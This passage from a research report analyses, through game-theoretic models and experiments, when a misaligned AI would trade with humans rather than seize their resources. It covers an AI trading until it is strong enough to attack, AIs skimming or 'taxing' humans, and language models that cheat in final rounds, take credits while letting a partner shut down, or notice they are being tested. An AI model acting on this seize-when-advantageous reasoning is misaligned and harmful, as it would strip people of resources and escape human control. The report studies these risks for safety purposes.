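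The two sides' arguments also depend on different things being observable. Barnett's argument only requires other AIs to notice the theft and act on it, so it can work even if humans don't understand how the AI thinks. Humans do need that understanding if they hand over power now in return for a promise the AI must keep later, and here Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case. Deals in which humans pay last avoid this problem if people can check the finished work, but the AI then has to be able to judge whether humans will pay.

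On the size of D, the sunlight argument assumes only that the AI could use Earth's resources slightly better than humans and would lose nothing by taking them. Barnett's argument requires the AI to lose more from seizure than it gains. Those losses could come from war damage, punishment and the end of other trade, and they don't have to be large if the AI can get most of what it wants elsewhere. But an AI would probably lose less from seizure as it got stronger, so abundant resources in space would protect people only as long as the AI still lost something by taking Earth's.

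## Two formal models of trade between humans and a misaligned AI

An AI deciding whether to take what humans own has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose, and two formal models quantify both. Salib and Goldstein ask when an AI would gain more from trading with humans than from going to war with them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, mostly considers an AI that humans can't fight and asks when it would still leave them enough to live on.

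### A war that neither side wants

Salib and Goldstein start with a game without trade. Humans and the AI can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking the AI means shutting it down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. Attacking humans means carrying out any plan that could stop them from pursuing their own goals. Each side would aim to disable the other permanently, since a survivor might strike back.

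| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. If the other side holds back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back as well. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

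The exact numbers matter less than their order. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, and that striking first is much better than defending. Humans have a reason to attack because a company owns everything its AI produces and would rather run an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than one whose goals overlap by 40%. Threats of further punishment barely affect an AI that already expects to be replaced.

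The model is meant for AIs of moderate power. Humans can control a weak AI without its cooperation, and an AI that could win at no risk would have no need to compromise.

Humans might try to make peace by promising not to delete the AI. In one version of the game, they keep it working for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500. The AI obeys because fighting back would bring it only 1,000, and humans get 3,500. But this arrangement fails if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would then have to give up more than 1,000 of the 3,999 to make the AI obey, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. Humans also lose whatever the AI gains from this kind of protection, so the AI has reason to doubt that it will last. Trade is more promising because both sides can gain from it.

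### How trade changes the comparison

Salib and Goldstein next let the two sides make enforceable contracts. Each side gains 3 from every exchange, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought.

But mutual attack is still an equilibrium. An AI that tries to trade while humans attack gets 0, when it could have gotten 1,000 by attacking too. Game theorists call this kind of game a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each hunt a hare instead if they doubt the other will help.

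The less trade is worth, the more confident the AI must be that humans will also trade. If it expects trade to bring 10,000 in total, it does better to trade when the chance that humans will is at least one in six. At 6,000 the chance must be at least 50%, and at 5,001 it must be at least 99.9%. Peace therefore becomes more fragile as the value of human trade falls, well before trade becomes worth less than an attack.

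Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger than those from war. They also suggest giving AIs rights early, while humans could still exploit them safely. Humans would be giving something up, so this would be a more convincing sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

### Why contracts and not reputation alone

In this model, contracts enforceable in court stop the AI from cheating on a single delivery, and the prospect of thousands more exchanges stops it from attacking. In the interview about the article, Filan asks whether reputation could prevent cheating instead of courts. Most purchases are too small to sue over, and a company that cheats its customers will soon face public complaints.

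Salib agrees that reputation matters a lot, but he thinks it works best in small groups whose members expect to deal with each other again. He and Goldstein draw on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who studied how neighbors settle disputes without going to court. An economy that includes AIs would have far more deals between strangers. Someone who pays an unfamiliar online seller $6,000 for a home battery relies partly on the seller's ratings, but also on being able to sue if the battery never arrives.

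The AI needs legal protection too. Salib asks Filan to imagine Apple in the legal position of today's AI systems, with no remedy when customers break large contracts or when the people who hold its bank passwords take the money. A good reputation with customers would help little. The argument is strong because an AI that can't keep its earnings gains almost nothing from trade, however useful humans are to it. Property rights can therefore raise v, the value of human trade to the AI, but only if that trade produces gains to protect.

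### Why more exchanges may not be enough

The figure of 1,667 exchanges leaves out any decline in the value of human work, as well as discounting. With both included, and with δ and g measured per exchange, all trade together is worth

**3 / (1 − δg)**

Trade now matches an attack worth 5,000 only if δg reaches 0.9994, the threshold that previously applied to δ alone. Even if the AI doesn't discount the future at all, this requires trade to lose no more than 0.06% of its value from one exchange to the next.

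Daily trade makes that threshold much easier to meet. Suppose the AI discounts the future by 5% a year.

| Yearly fall in the value of trade | Value of all trade to the AI | Worth more than an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 21,300 | Yes |
| 10% | about 7,000 | Yes |
| 20% | about 4,000 | No |

Daily trade can therefore survive a fairly quick decline. Trading more than once a day would help only if the extra exchanges added value. Computers can make deals every second, but people still work at human speed. If a day's work is worth 3, splitting it into 86,400 one-second deals makes each deal worth about 0.00003 and leaves the total unchanged. Smaller deals reduce what the AI could gain by not paying a bill, but they don't make an attack less valuable.

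Even 3 is a high estimate of human trade value per exchange. In Salib and Goldstein's contract game, each side has 1 without a deal, so the exchange adds only 2. If a successful attacker would still have that 1, human trade value is 2 per exchange and the break-even point is 2,500 exchanges.

The 10% case also gets worse with time. The value of future trade falls from about 5,100 after three years to 4,600 after four, at which point the AI would gain by attacking. Salib concedes to Filan that if both sides can predict that trade will end fairly soon, backward induction leads to conflict now, though he thinks an end date two million years away would make no difference. The argument depends on both sides believing that trade might continue indefinitely. Salib would still rather know more about how long trade will last, because humans could then use the early years of trade to shape what comes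 later, for example by making an AI's rights conditional on its accepting slower AI progress.

### Trading first and attacking later

One of the model's rules makes peace look safer than it is. When a player attacks, its total payoff is the one in the attack table, regardless of what it earned before. An AI that has earned 6,000 from 2,000 exchanges and then defeats humanity finishes with 5,000, which is 1,000 less than it had before attacking. A real AI would presumably keep its 6,000 and add whatever it seized.

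The effect is clearest in the three-round game in Salib and Goldstein's appendix. An honest exchange brings each side 4, a one-sided attack brings the attacker 10, and if both attack they get 2 each. An AI that has traded honestly for two rounds has 8. Trading once more takes it to 12, while attacking would leave it with 10, so it trades. Both sides can foresee this, so they cooperate from the start.

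Now suppose the attacker keeps its earlier earnings. In the last round, trading still brings the AI's total to 12, but attacking a peaceful opponent brings it to 18. Humans have the same incentive, so both attack and gain 2. In the second round, trading would earn 4, followed by 2 in the last round, which is less than the 10 from attacking at once. The first round works the same way, so both sides attack immediately and finish with 2 instead of 12.

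If trade has no known final round, letting the attacker keep its earnings does less damage, because the AI still has future trade to lose. But its past profits no longer deter it. Under the original rule, an AI that had already earned more than 5,000 would never attack, even if humans had nothing left to sell. But Salib and Goldstein themselves write that if human labor loses its value, the AI's best strategy will again be to seize human resources, and their scheme will provide no safety.

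The AI's gain from attacking may also grow. Humans earn 3 from each exchange too, and if they save half of it, they own 3,000 more after 2,000 exchanges. If the AI could seize those savings intact, an attack would be worth 8,000 instead of 5,000, and δg would have to be above 0.9996.

Salib and Goldstein discuss an AI that trades peacefully, uses its earnings to become stronger, and attacks once it can't lose. They reply that war would have come at once if the AI had no rights, so at worst rights delay it. They accept that humans might have had some chance in the early war and none in the later one.

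To prevent this, they would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and perhaps from getting better at the tasks humans do best. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Slowing AI's progress at human tasks would keep v high, and threatening the chip supply would lower D, the gain from cheating. The legal limits work only if humans can enforce them before the AI is strong enough to ignore them.

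### The AI that wants prime numbers

Salib and Goldstein defend the assumption that trade would last with the example of an AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than humans at every task, but it has a limited supply of chips. If it uses a chip to steer a robot around its server racks, that chip isn't finding primes. It can instead have a person look after the racks in exchange for, say, the formula for a vaccine. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI always has a better use for its chips than steering robots.

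As in Smith's argument, this works only if the AI is short of chips rather than energy, which people also need. Salib and Goldstein think a more powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be scarce again. They also argue that a more capable AI will generally gain more from trade, because its time is worth more.

Some made-up numbers show when that is true. Suppose the AI finds 1,000 primes per hour of computing on one chip, and steering the robot takes half an hour of that computing. Hiring a person instead frees the half hour, which lets the AI find 500 more primes, before subtracting the person's pay. If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes, the same help lets it find 5,000 more. But a chip stolen from humans now also yields 10,000 primes an hour, so the gain from stealing has grown just as fast.

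If the AI also learns to steer the robot with a hundredth of the computing, the person's help saves only enough computing to find 50 primes, while a stolen chip still yields 10,000 primes an hour. Chips will always be valuable to an AI that wants primes, but human help is valuable only if it saves a lot of chip time.

Salib and Goldstein also note that an AI could buy land or machines from people whose labor it doesn't want. That gives it a reason to keep the peace only until it has bought what it needs.

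### Punishment, rivals and taxes

Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It gives no weight to human welfare, so it will steal the zinc if stealing serves its goal better than buying. Thompson considers four situations that differ in what humans can do about theft.

In the most favorable one, humans can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity. They will do so only if they would lose less by punishing than they lost to the theft. If the zinc is worth 10 to them and they would lose 4 by punishing, they punish, and an AI that foresees this buys the zinc. If the AI takes only 3 worth of zinc at a time, they don't punish it. Thompson compares this to the petty crime that every society tolerates. His game has only one round, so it leaves out the possibility that humans would punish small thefts to deter later ones. As long as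 the threat of punishment is credible, the value of human trade hardly matters, because even an AI that gains very little by trading does better to trade than to be punished.

The next AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. If it steals everything, humans move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The AI can avoid this by *skimming*, or taking little enough that they stay. Write S for what it gets by taking everything once, s for what it can take in each later period after humans have left, and T for what it gets each period by skimming. Skimming is at least as good as taking everything if

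**T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)**

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

This is the basic honesty condition with D = S − T, the extra amount the AI gains now by taking everything, and v = T − s, the amount it loses in every later period. The table uses S = 100 and s = 5.

| Skimmed per period (T) | Extra gain now from taking everything | Loss in each later period | Lowest discount factor at which the AI holds back |
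|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 15 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 92 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | None |

As T falls toward s, the AI has to be more patient. When T reaches 5, no amount of patience is enough, because skimming brings the AI no more than it could get from what is left after total theft.

If S, T and s all shrink at the same rate, δg replaces δ. With T = 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, the AI holds back as long as the decline is no faster than about 11% per period. But if most of S is land and machinery that keeps its value, the gain from taking everything grows as T shrinks, and the condition fails sooner.

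Humans can also lose their protection if s rises. Suppose the AI learns to run the mines with its own robots. If the mines yield 15 per period without humans, the AI keeps skimming 20 only if its discount factor is at least 0.94. If they yield 20 or more, it takes everything no matter how patient it is.

Rivals help only if they want what humans produce and don't agree among themselves to divide it up. The threat to move is also strongest when the value comes from people's skill or effort, and weakest when it comes from land or a mine, which they can't take with them.

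In the third situation, people have no rival to turn to. Thompson now calls the AI's restrained option taxation, but the condition is the same. People who lose everything have no reason to produce much again, so a patient AI leaves them enough to keep working. The economist Mancur Olson applied this reasoning to human rulers, who he said have an "encompassing interest" in their subjects' output.

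Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that if such an AI became dominant anyway, it would also have less reason to leave humans anything. In the example with T = 20, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would take everything.

He also suggests that the AI might promise to limit its own taxes so that people produce more. If the promise raised tax income from 20 to 25, a discount factor of 0.79 would be enough instead of 0.84. Nobody could enforce the limit, though, so it would last only as long as the AI gained by keeping it.

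### Payment in advance

Thompson's last AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in what humans produce later. If humans have surplus zinc, the AI steals it. But humans move first in this game and can produce only what they need, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay before humans produce it.

Here E is what a purchase is worth to the AI, and I is what it gets by ignoring humans and doing something else. The zinc comes later, so the AI multiplies E by a discount factor for the wait, β. It pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or

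**β ≥ I / E**

Suppose I is 10. If E is 20, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.5. If E falls to 12.5, β has to be at least 0.8, and at 10.5 it has to be above 0.95. Once E falls to 10, the AI won't pay however patient it is, because it can do equally well without humans and without waiting.

The difference between E and I is human trade value. In this game, it only has to make up for what the AI loses by waiting, because people have kept the gain from stealing very small. With β at 0.95, the AI keeps paying until that value falls from 10 to about 0.53. In the other situations without punishment, the AI would stop holding back while trade was still worth much more.

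This result depends on people having almost nothing else the AI wants. Thompson ranks robbing them last among the AI's options because what little they have isn't worth the effort. If they live on land that would be worth 15 to the AI, and E is 12, the AI takes the land. The result also requires that people be free to refuse to work. The game ends when they deliver the zinc, so the AI has no opportunity to take back its payment.

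People might also break the deal by taking payment in advance and then not producing the zinc. Thompson says they would keep their word because the AI would otherwise take what they have. But he has already assumed that robbing people who produce only for themselves isn't worth the AI's time. The threat makes sense if people who break the deal still hold part of the advance, or if the AI wants to show others that it collects its debts, but the model includes neither possibility.

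### An AI that needs nothing from humans

Thompson's equations take the value of human output as given. In a footnote, he bases it on comparative advantage, since the AI could use its computing power to design nanomachines or plan engineering projects in space instead of producing zinc. But this argument doesn't show that T is well above what the AI could get by running the mines itself.

He briefly considers an AI that is indifferent to humans' resources, perhaps because it supplies itself with everything it needs. He says such an AI would have little reason to steal but might still do harm, such as by polluting. Humans could then pay it to stop. He relies on Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain over side effects if it is cheap enough to write and enforce an agreement. Humans would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were greater.

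But humans may not have anything the AI wants enough to stop polluting. Suppose humans lose 1,000 from the pollution, and the AI would lose 50 by stopping it. If the most valuable thing humans can offer is worth 2 to the AI, there is no deal. Greater harm makes people willing to give up more, but it doesn't make what they have more useful to the AI. An AI that doesn't need human labor may also still want human resources such as land or sunlight.

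### Survival without honest dealing

Even when Thompson's AI holds back, it pays for what it gets in only two of the four situations.

| What humans can do about theft | What the AI does if it holds back | Does it pay for what it gets? |
|---|---|---|
| Punish it | Buys zinc | Yes |
| Move to a rival AI | Skims | No |
| Nothing | Taxes | No |
| Refuse to produce a surplus | Pays in advance | Yes |

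An AI that skims or taxes never chooses to trade, because taking part of the zinc for free is always better for it than buying. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery. An AI that owned people might give them food, health care and education, but only to the extent that this increased what it could extract from them. Once their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them, the AI would no longer have this reason to provide for them.

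His payoffs don't fit his description of human welfare as getting worse from each situation to the next. Humans get the same best result when the AI pays in advance as when they can punish theft, and under taxation they only lose. The taxed humans do badly because the model gives them no choices. If they could refuse to produce a surplus, the dominant AI might have to pay them, unless it could force them to work.

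### What the models assume about human trade value

Both models hold the value of human trade constant and justify this with comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein's model requires paid trade to be worth more to the AI than everything it could win in a war. For Thompson's skimming and taxing AIs, people only have to produce more when the AI holds back than it could get after robbing them. He concludes that complete theft happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But the calculations above show that human output also has to be valuable enough to prevent complete theft. With T at 8, even an AI with a discount factor of 0.96, which few people would call impatient, takes everything.

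The models also give very different results when human trade declines in value. Suppose its value falls by 10% a year and the AI discounts the future by 5% a year.

- With daily exchanges that start at 3 and an attack worth 5,000, trade deters the AI for a little over three years.
- With taxation that starts at T = 20 and s = 5, and total theft always worth 100, the AI holds back at first but takes everything a year later.
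- With payment in advance, E starting at 20, I fixed at 10 and a year's wait for delivery, the AI is still willing to pay after 27 years.

I chose these starting values for illustration, so the dates themselves mean little.

The two models reach different results because they treat theft differently. War or total seizure offers a large gain that trade has to outweigh, and if both sides foresee the date when it no longer will, cooperation can break down earlier. With advance payments, each payment stands alone, so cooperation doesn't break down early in this way, and trade has to be worth only slightly more than the wait. Advance payment has this advantage only while people own little that the AI would want to take, and people who live on investments and land would own a great deal.

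## Controlled experiments: people and language models in repeated games

Thompson's model and Salib and Goldstein's both assume that each side works out what future dealings are worth and acts accordingly. Experiments can test whether people and language models behave roughly this way. Most experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, because its payoffs let researchers set the value of cooperating and the gain from cheating separately. Two players play a match of several rounds, then each usually starts a new match with someone else.

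### People who might meet again

Laboratory experiments use the chance of another round as the discount factor. If a match has a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a point in the next round is worth three-quarters of a point now. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled the raw data from 15 papers, most of which used this method. The pooled data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people.

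They rescale every game so that a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and a round of mutual cheating is worth 0. This sets v to 1, and the basic honesty condition becomes

**δ ≥ D / (1 + D)**

where D is the extra gain from cheating a cooperative partner. In their first match, 51% of people cooperated in the opening round if the condition held, and 34% did if it failed. By the fifteenth match, the figures were 53% and 17%. With experience, most people stopped cooperating where the theory says cooperation can't last.

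The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of opening-round cooperation when D is 0.5. At that value, the break-even chance of another round is one-third, so the top row does not meet the condition.

| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The first experiments of this kind, in the 1970s and 1980s, had people play only one match under each set of conditions. They found that the prospect of future dealings had a small effect, and for years economists were unsure how much it mattered.

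Even experienced players often cheated when the condition held, partly because they couldn't be sure of their partners. Suppose a player thinks that a partner is equally likely to cooperate until cheated or to cheat from the start. Cooperating is then the better choice only if

**δ / (1 − δ) ≥ D + the loss from being cheated**

By the fifteenth match, 63% of people cooperated in the opening round where this stricter condition held, compared with 20% where it failed. Where it held, the size of the loss from being cheated still mattered. In two experiments with an 87.5% chance of another round, D was one-third in the first and one-half in the second, but the loss was about ten times as large in the second. Cooperation in the seventh match was 86% in the first experiment and about a third in the second.

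This is a problem for the machine shop, which risks stock worth 50 to gain 10 per period. People in that position may refuse to deal even while the AI still has good reason to be honest.

### People who know the last round

A match with a random ending resembles human trade that could suddenly lose its value at any time, while one with a fixed number of rounds resembles trade that both sides know will be worthless after a certain date. Dal Bó compared the two in 2005, using matches of the same expected length, and found significantly more cooperation when the ending was random. Other researchers found the same in games of trust, once people had played dozens of matches. In an experiment on contributions to a shared fund, average contributions showed no such difference, but they fell more sharply by the end when people knew which round was last.

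In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) studied how cooperation breaks down as players approach a known last round. They reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 people and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. Each player earned 51 points in a round if both cooperated and 39 if both cheated. When the temptation to cheat was mild, a player who cheated a cooperating partner earned 63 points and the partner earned 22. When it was strong, the cheater earned 87 and the partner earned 5.

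Backward induction predicts cheating from the first round in all four versions, but the students' behavior depended heavily on what cooperation was worth. In the eight-round match with a mild temptation to cheat, two players who cooperate throughout earn 408 points each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner from the start, and gets no cooperation afterward, earns 336. Cooperating once with a partner who always cheats earns 17 points less than cheating too. If those are the only two kinds of player, cooperating is worth the risk if at least 19% of partners are cooperative. The table gives this break-even percentage for each version.

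| Rounds | Temptation | Share of cooperative partners needed | Opening-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mild | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |
| 8 | Strong | 41% | Mostly 40–60% |
| 4 | Mild | 41% | Mostly 40–60% |
| 4 | Strong | 100% | Fell to about 20% |

Researchers had often assumed that people cooperate more in longer matches because they have trouble reasoning backward through many rounds. The two middle rows are evidence against this explanation. One match was twice as long as the other, but people cooperated about as often in the opening round of each, because the risk of cooperating was equally worth taking in both.

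Cooperation did break down earlier as players gained experience, but the change was slow. In the eight-round version with a mild temptation to cheat, the most common round for cooperation to break down (excluding the first) moved one round earlier for every ten matches. At first, a rise in average cooperation hid this shift. The rise came as many beginners stopped switching back and forth between cooperating and cheating and settled into cooperating until a chosen round. This helps explain why earlier experimenters disagreed about whether experience leads people to cheat sooner.

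To see how more experience would affect cooperation, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated up to 1,000 matches. Opening-round cooperation could stay above 80% in the version most favorable to cooperation, but in the other three it soon dropped below 10%. When simulated students from the favorable version faced the strong temptation instead, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches.

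These students learned by playing many games to the end. Humanity would go through the decline of its trade with AI only once, so people would probably not anticipate the ending and stop cooperating at once. But an AI could practice the decline many times in simulation, and might then start cheating while humans still expected honest dealing.

### Doubts about the partner

Reputation theory offers another reason why people cooperate even when they know when the game will end: each suspects that the other may be a cooperative type. In a direct test from 1993, reviewed by Embrey and colleagues, Andreoni and Miller had people play 20 matches of ten rounds. In some versions, people knew they might be facing a computer that began by cooperating and then copied its partner's last move. People cooperated most when the chance of facing the computer was 50%. When it was 0.1%, they cooperated about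 as much as people in ordinary matches, and both groups cooperated more than people who changed partners every round.

By the end of the session, more than 60% of players in ten-round matches cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last. Theory predicts roughly this pattern for a calculating player with a reputation to protect. The 0.1% chance may have made no difference because people already suspected that some human partners were cooperative.

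People also act on such suspicions when they can choose whether to deal. Hauk and Nagel (2001) let players take a sure payment instead of playing. Those who chose to play cooperated much more than people who had no choice. But cooperation was no higher once those who stayed out were counted, and it was lower when a match required both players' consent. Schneider and Weber (2013) let people choose how long to stay with a partner, and found that people who return cooperation were more likely to choose long relationships. Cooperation was higher in long relationships that people had chosen than in equally long ones that the experimenters imposed.

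A machine can be a good partner in these games without any concern for the other player. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) tested a learning algorithm that chooses among strategies based on their expected points. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games, and in the final study the researchers hid whether each partner was a person or the algorithm. Letting players exchange preset messages doubled mutual cooperation, whether two people were playing or a person and the algorithm.

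Two copies of the algorithm cooperated more than two people did. Once the algorithm began cooperating, it rarely stopped, and it usually did what it had announced because it generated its messages from its plans. Many people broke promises or abandoned a cooperative partner, and they nearly always earned less as a result. The algorithm was therefore more reliable than people in games that rewarded reliability, but the researchers did not test how it would behave once its partner had little left to offer.

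### Language models that know the end

The first language-model study in this section resembles the experiments with a known end. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, presented as an investment game. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 7 and the partner got 2. In this report's terms, v and D are both 2. The researchers told each model that its partner was a person from an online pool, but the partner's moves came from a script.

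One script was generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving cheating. The other cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while taking advantage of it. The researchers also gave the partner a good, bad or unknown reputation, supposedly based on a questionnaire, and showed the model a picture of the partner's face after each round.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 180 matches. Averaged over the three models, they cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. A good reputation rather than a bad one raised cooperation from 42% to 62%. The faces had no significant effect overall, although they had influenced an older generation of models.

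The models diverged in the last round. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of its last rounds, GPT-5.2 in none, and Gemini 3 Flash in 55. Gemini cooperated in 26 of 30 last rounds with partners who had a good reputation and in 9 of 30 with partners who had a bad one. People in an earlier experiment with the same design cooperated about half the time.

In that round, at least, GPT-5.2 behaved as a calculating type would, often predicting that its partner would cooperate and cheating anyway. But it had mostly cooperated until then, so foreseeing the end did not make its cooperation unravel. It had little reason to start cheating sooner, because its scripted partner would never cheat first. The researchers also reset the models after every match, so the models couldn't learn from earlier endings as the students had.

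Claude cooperated in the last round, when doing so couldn't earn it anything later in the match. It may have a fixed habit of returning kindness, like the honest type in reputation theory, or it may have been doing what it thought the experimenters wanted. Both explanations predict the same behavior in a 20-round game with a generous partner, but they could predict very different behavior when an AI has a lot to gain and nobody is testing it.

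The same researchers checked whether the models understood the payoffs by testing them on a variant of the game in which cooperating always earns more. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying their partners' moves. So when an older model doesn't cooperate, that is only weak evidence that it calculated a gain from cheating. Open-weight models varied even more. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with partners who had a bad reputation, even when those partners were generous, while Llama 4 hardly distinguished between generous and exploitative partners.

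### Models told to maximize their own score

Tewolde and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by telling each model to maximize its own points. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played one another in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games about trust, undercutting on price, and contributions to a shared fund.

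When the models met only once, all except the older GPT-4o cheated nearly every time. The researchers then tried several arrangements that should make cooperation worthwhile. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. To test reputation, they changed the partners every round and showed players each new partner's recent record. In one version, the record also covered how that partner's past partners had behaved. The remaining arrangements let players hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or agree to a contract under which cheats would compensate their victims.

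The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The last column gives this share after high-scoring models had become more common and low-scoring ones rarer.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
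| Repeated dealings | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. The strong results for contracts are encouraging for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, though the experiment enforced every contract automatically.

Reputation worked worst, which matters because humans would have to rely on it for protection once their own trade was worth little. The models punished partners who had cheated in the previous round by cheating them 80% to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. If good conduct does so little to win new partners' trust, an AI loses little by ruining its reputation, so ρ in the earlier formula would be small.

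Raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made almost no difference to how much the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner. This is consistent with the honesty condition, because v and D were both 1, which put the break-even chance at 50%, below both values tested. People, unlike the models, cooperate more as the chance rises above the minimum. The researchers would have needed to test chances below 50% to find out whether the models would turn dishonest when the future became too short. With reputation, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests.

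### When others can see the choice

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate cooperation that serves a model's own interests from concern for the other side. They tested newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1) in a made-up economy where each AI must pay 10 credits per round to keep running. An AI whose balance falls below zero shuts down for good. Every partner was another AI. The prompt mentioned future rounds but gave no end date.

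The models chose between packages of work that brought different amounts to themselves and their partners. In the basic version, the partner would not learn of the choice. In the public version, future partners could see it. A model that cooperates only for its reputation should be more generous in the public version.

GPT-5.6 Sol partly fits that description. In public, it gave more weight to its partner's credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred. GLM 5.3 responded similarly with partners unlike itself. Claude Fable 5.1 was highly generous, valuing most partners' credits as much as its own, and publicity had little effect on it.

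In the choice that comes closest to offering a large, irreversible gain at a partner's expense, the partner has 9 credits and needs one more to survive. The model can either let the partner have that credit or take 100 credits for itself and let the partner shut down. Claude Fable 5.1 generally saved the partner, though less often if the partner had a history of spending spare resources on video games. GPT-5.6 Sol took the credits less than half the time with most partners. Making the choice public did not make Sol more willing to save them, although it did more small favors when its reputation was at stake.

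Sol also often took the 100 credits when the prompt described the partner as a different model with similar capabilities. This is at most a hint that Sol may see a partner as dispensable when it can do only what Sol can already do, because the prompt gave Sol no ongoing benefit from any partner's work. Sol often let a copy of itself shut down too, apparently because it cared about the two copies' combined credits.

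When the prompt described a training evaluation that rewarded each model for its own credits, Sol and GLM became much less generous, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favor copies of itself over other AIs. Perrault and Wilder warn that framing can dramatically change what current models do, so results from one setting may not carry over to another. They expect later models to have more stable tendencies, because developers will want autonomous agents to behave consistently.

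### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments lowers the value of cooperation a little each round while keeping the gain from cheating fixed. Dal Bó and Fréchette include only data in which the payoffs and the chance of another round stay the same throughout a match. They mention one closer experiment, in which Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs partway through so that steady cooperation was no longer self-sustaining. Cooperation fell quickly, which agrees with the honesty condition but doesn't show what people do when they can foresee such a change.

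The players are also too equal, because the victim of cheating in a prisoner's dilemma can cheat back just as hard in the next round. A cheat can't take the victim's future earnings or remove the victim's power to retaliate. Perrault and Wilder's shutdown choice allows both, but only in a fictional economy with imaginary credits. The stakes are small too. People in Embrey and colleagues' experiment took home $12 to $35, and de Melo and colleagues told the models about a $30 lottery that no model could win.

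Language models raise a further difficulty because their training data includes a great deal of human writing about these games. In the study by de Melo and colleagues, several models explained their moves by naming the well-known strategy of copying a partner's last move. When textbook advice fits the incentives, a model that follows it will behave much like one that has weighed the future against the gain from cheating. Developers also train models to be helpful, which could make them kinder to a supposed human partner than an AI with its own goals would be. De Melo and colleagues used only supposedly human partners, while the other two teams paired models with AIs, so none of the three studies shows whether a model would treat a human worse than an equally useful AI.

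Some models noticed that they were being tested. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its answers in Perrault and Wilder's basic version, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Both may have noticed more often than that, since they often didn't mention being tested even when the prompt told them outright that they were. The models' stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to their behavior. For example, several changes in how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

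A more direct test would copy the machine shop but replace the stock with a partner's savings. Taking the savings would end all dealings with that partner. In one version, the gain from cooperating would shrink by 10% each round while the savings stayed the same. In the other, the gain would stay the same, but each round would have a 10% chance of being the last. With the shop's numbers, a calculating player would eventually take the savings in the first version but leave them alone in the second.

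## Historical and field evidence: how strong parties treated partners they needed less

Unlike the laboratory games, history includes cases in which one side could take nearly everything the other owned. The case closest to this report's question is the settlement of North America, where colonists and then the United States traded with Native nations, bought their land, and later took much of what remained by force.

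### Raid or trade

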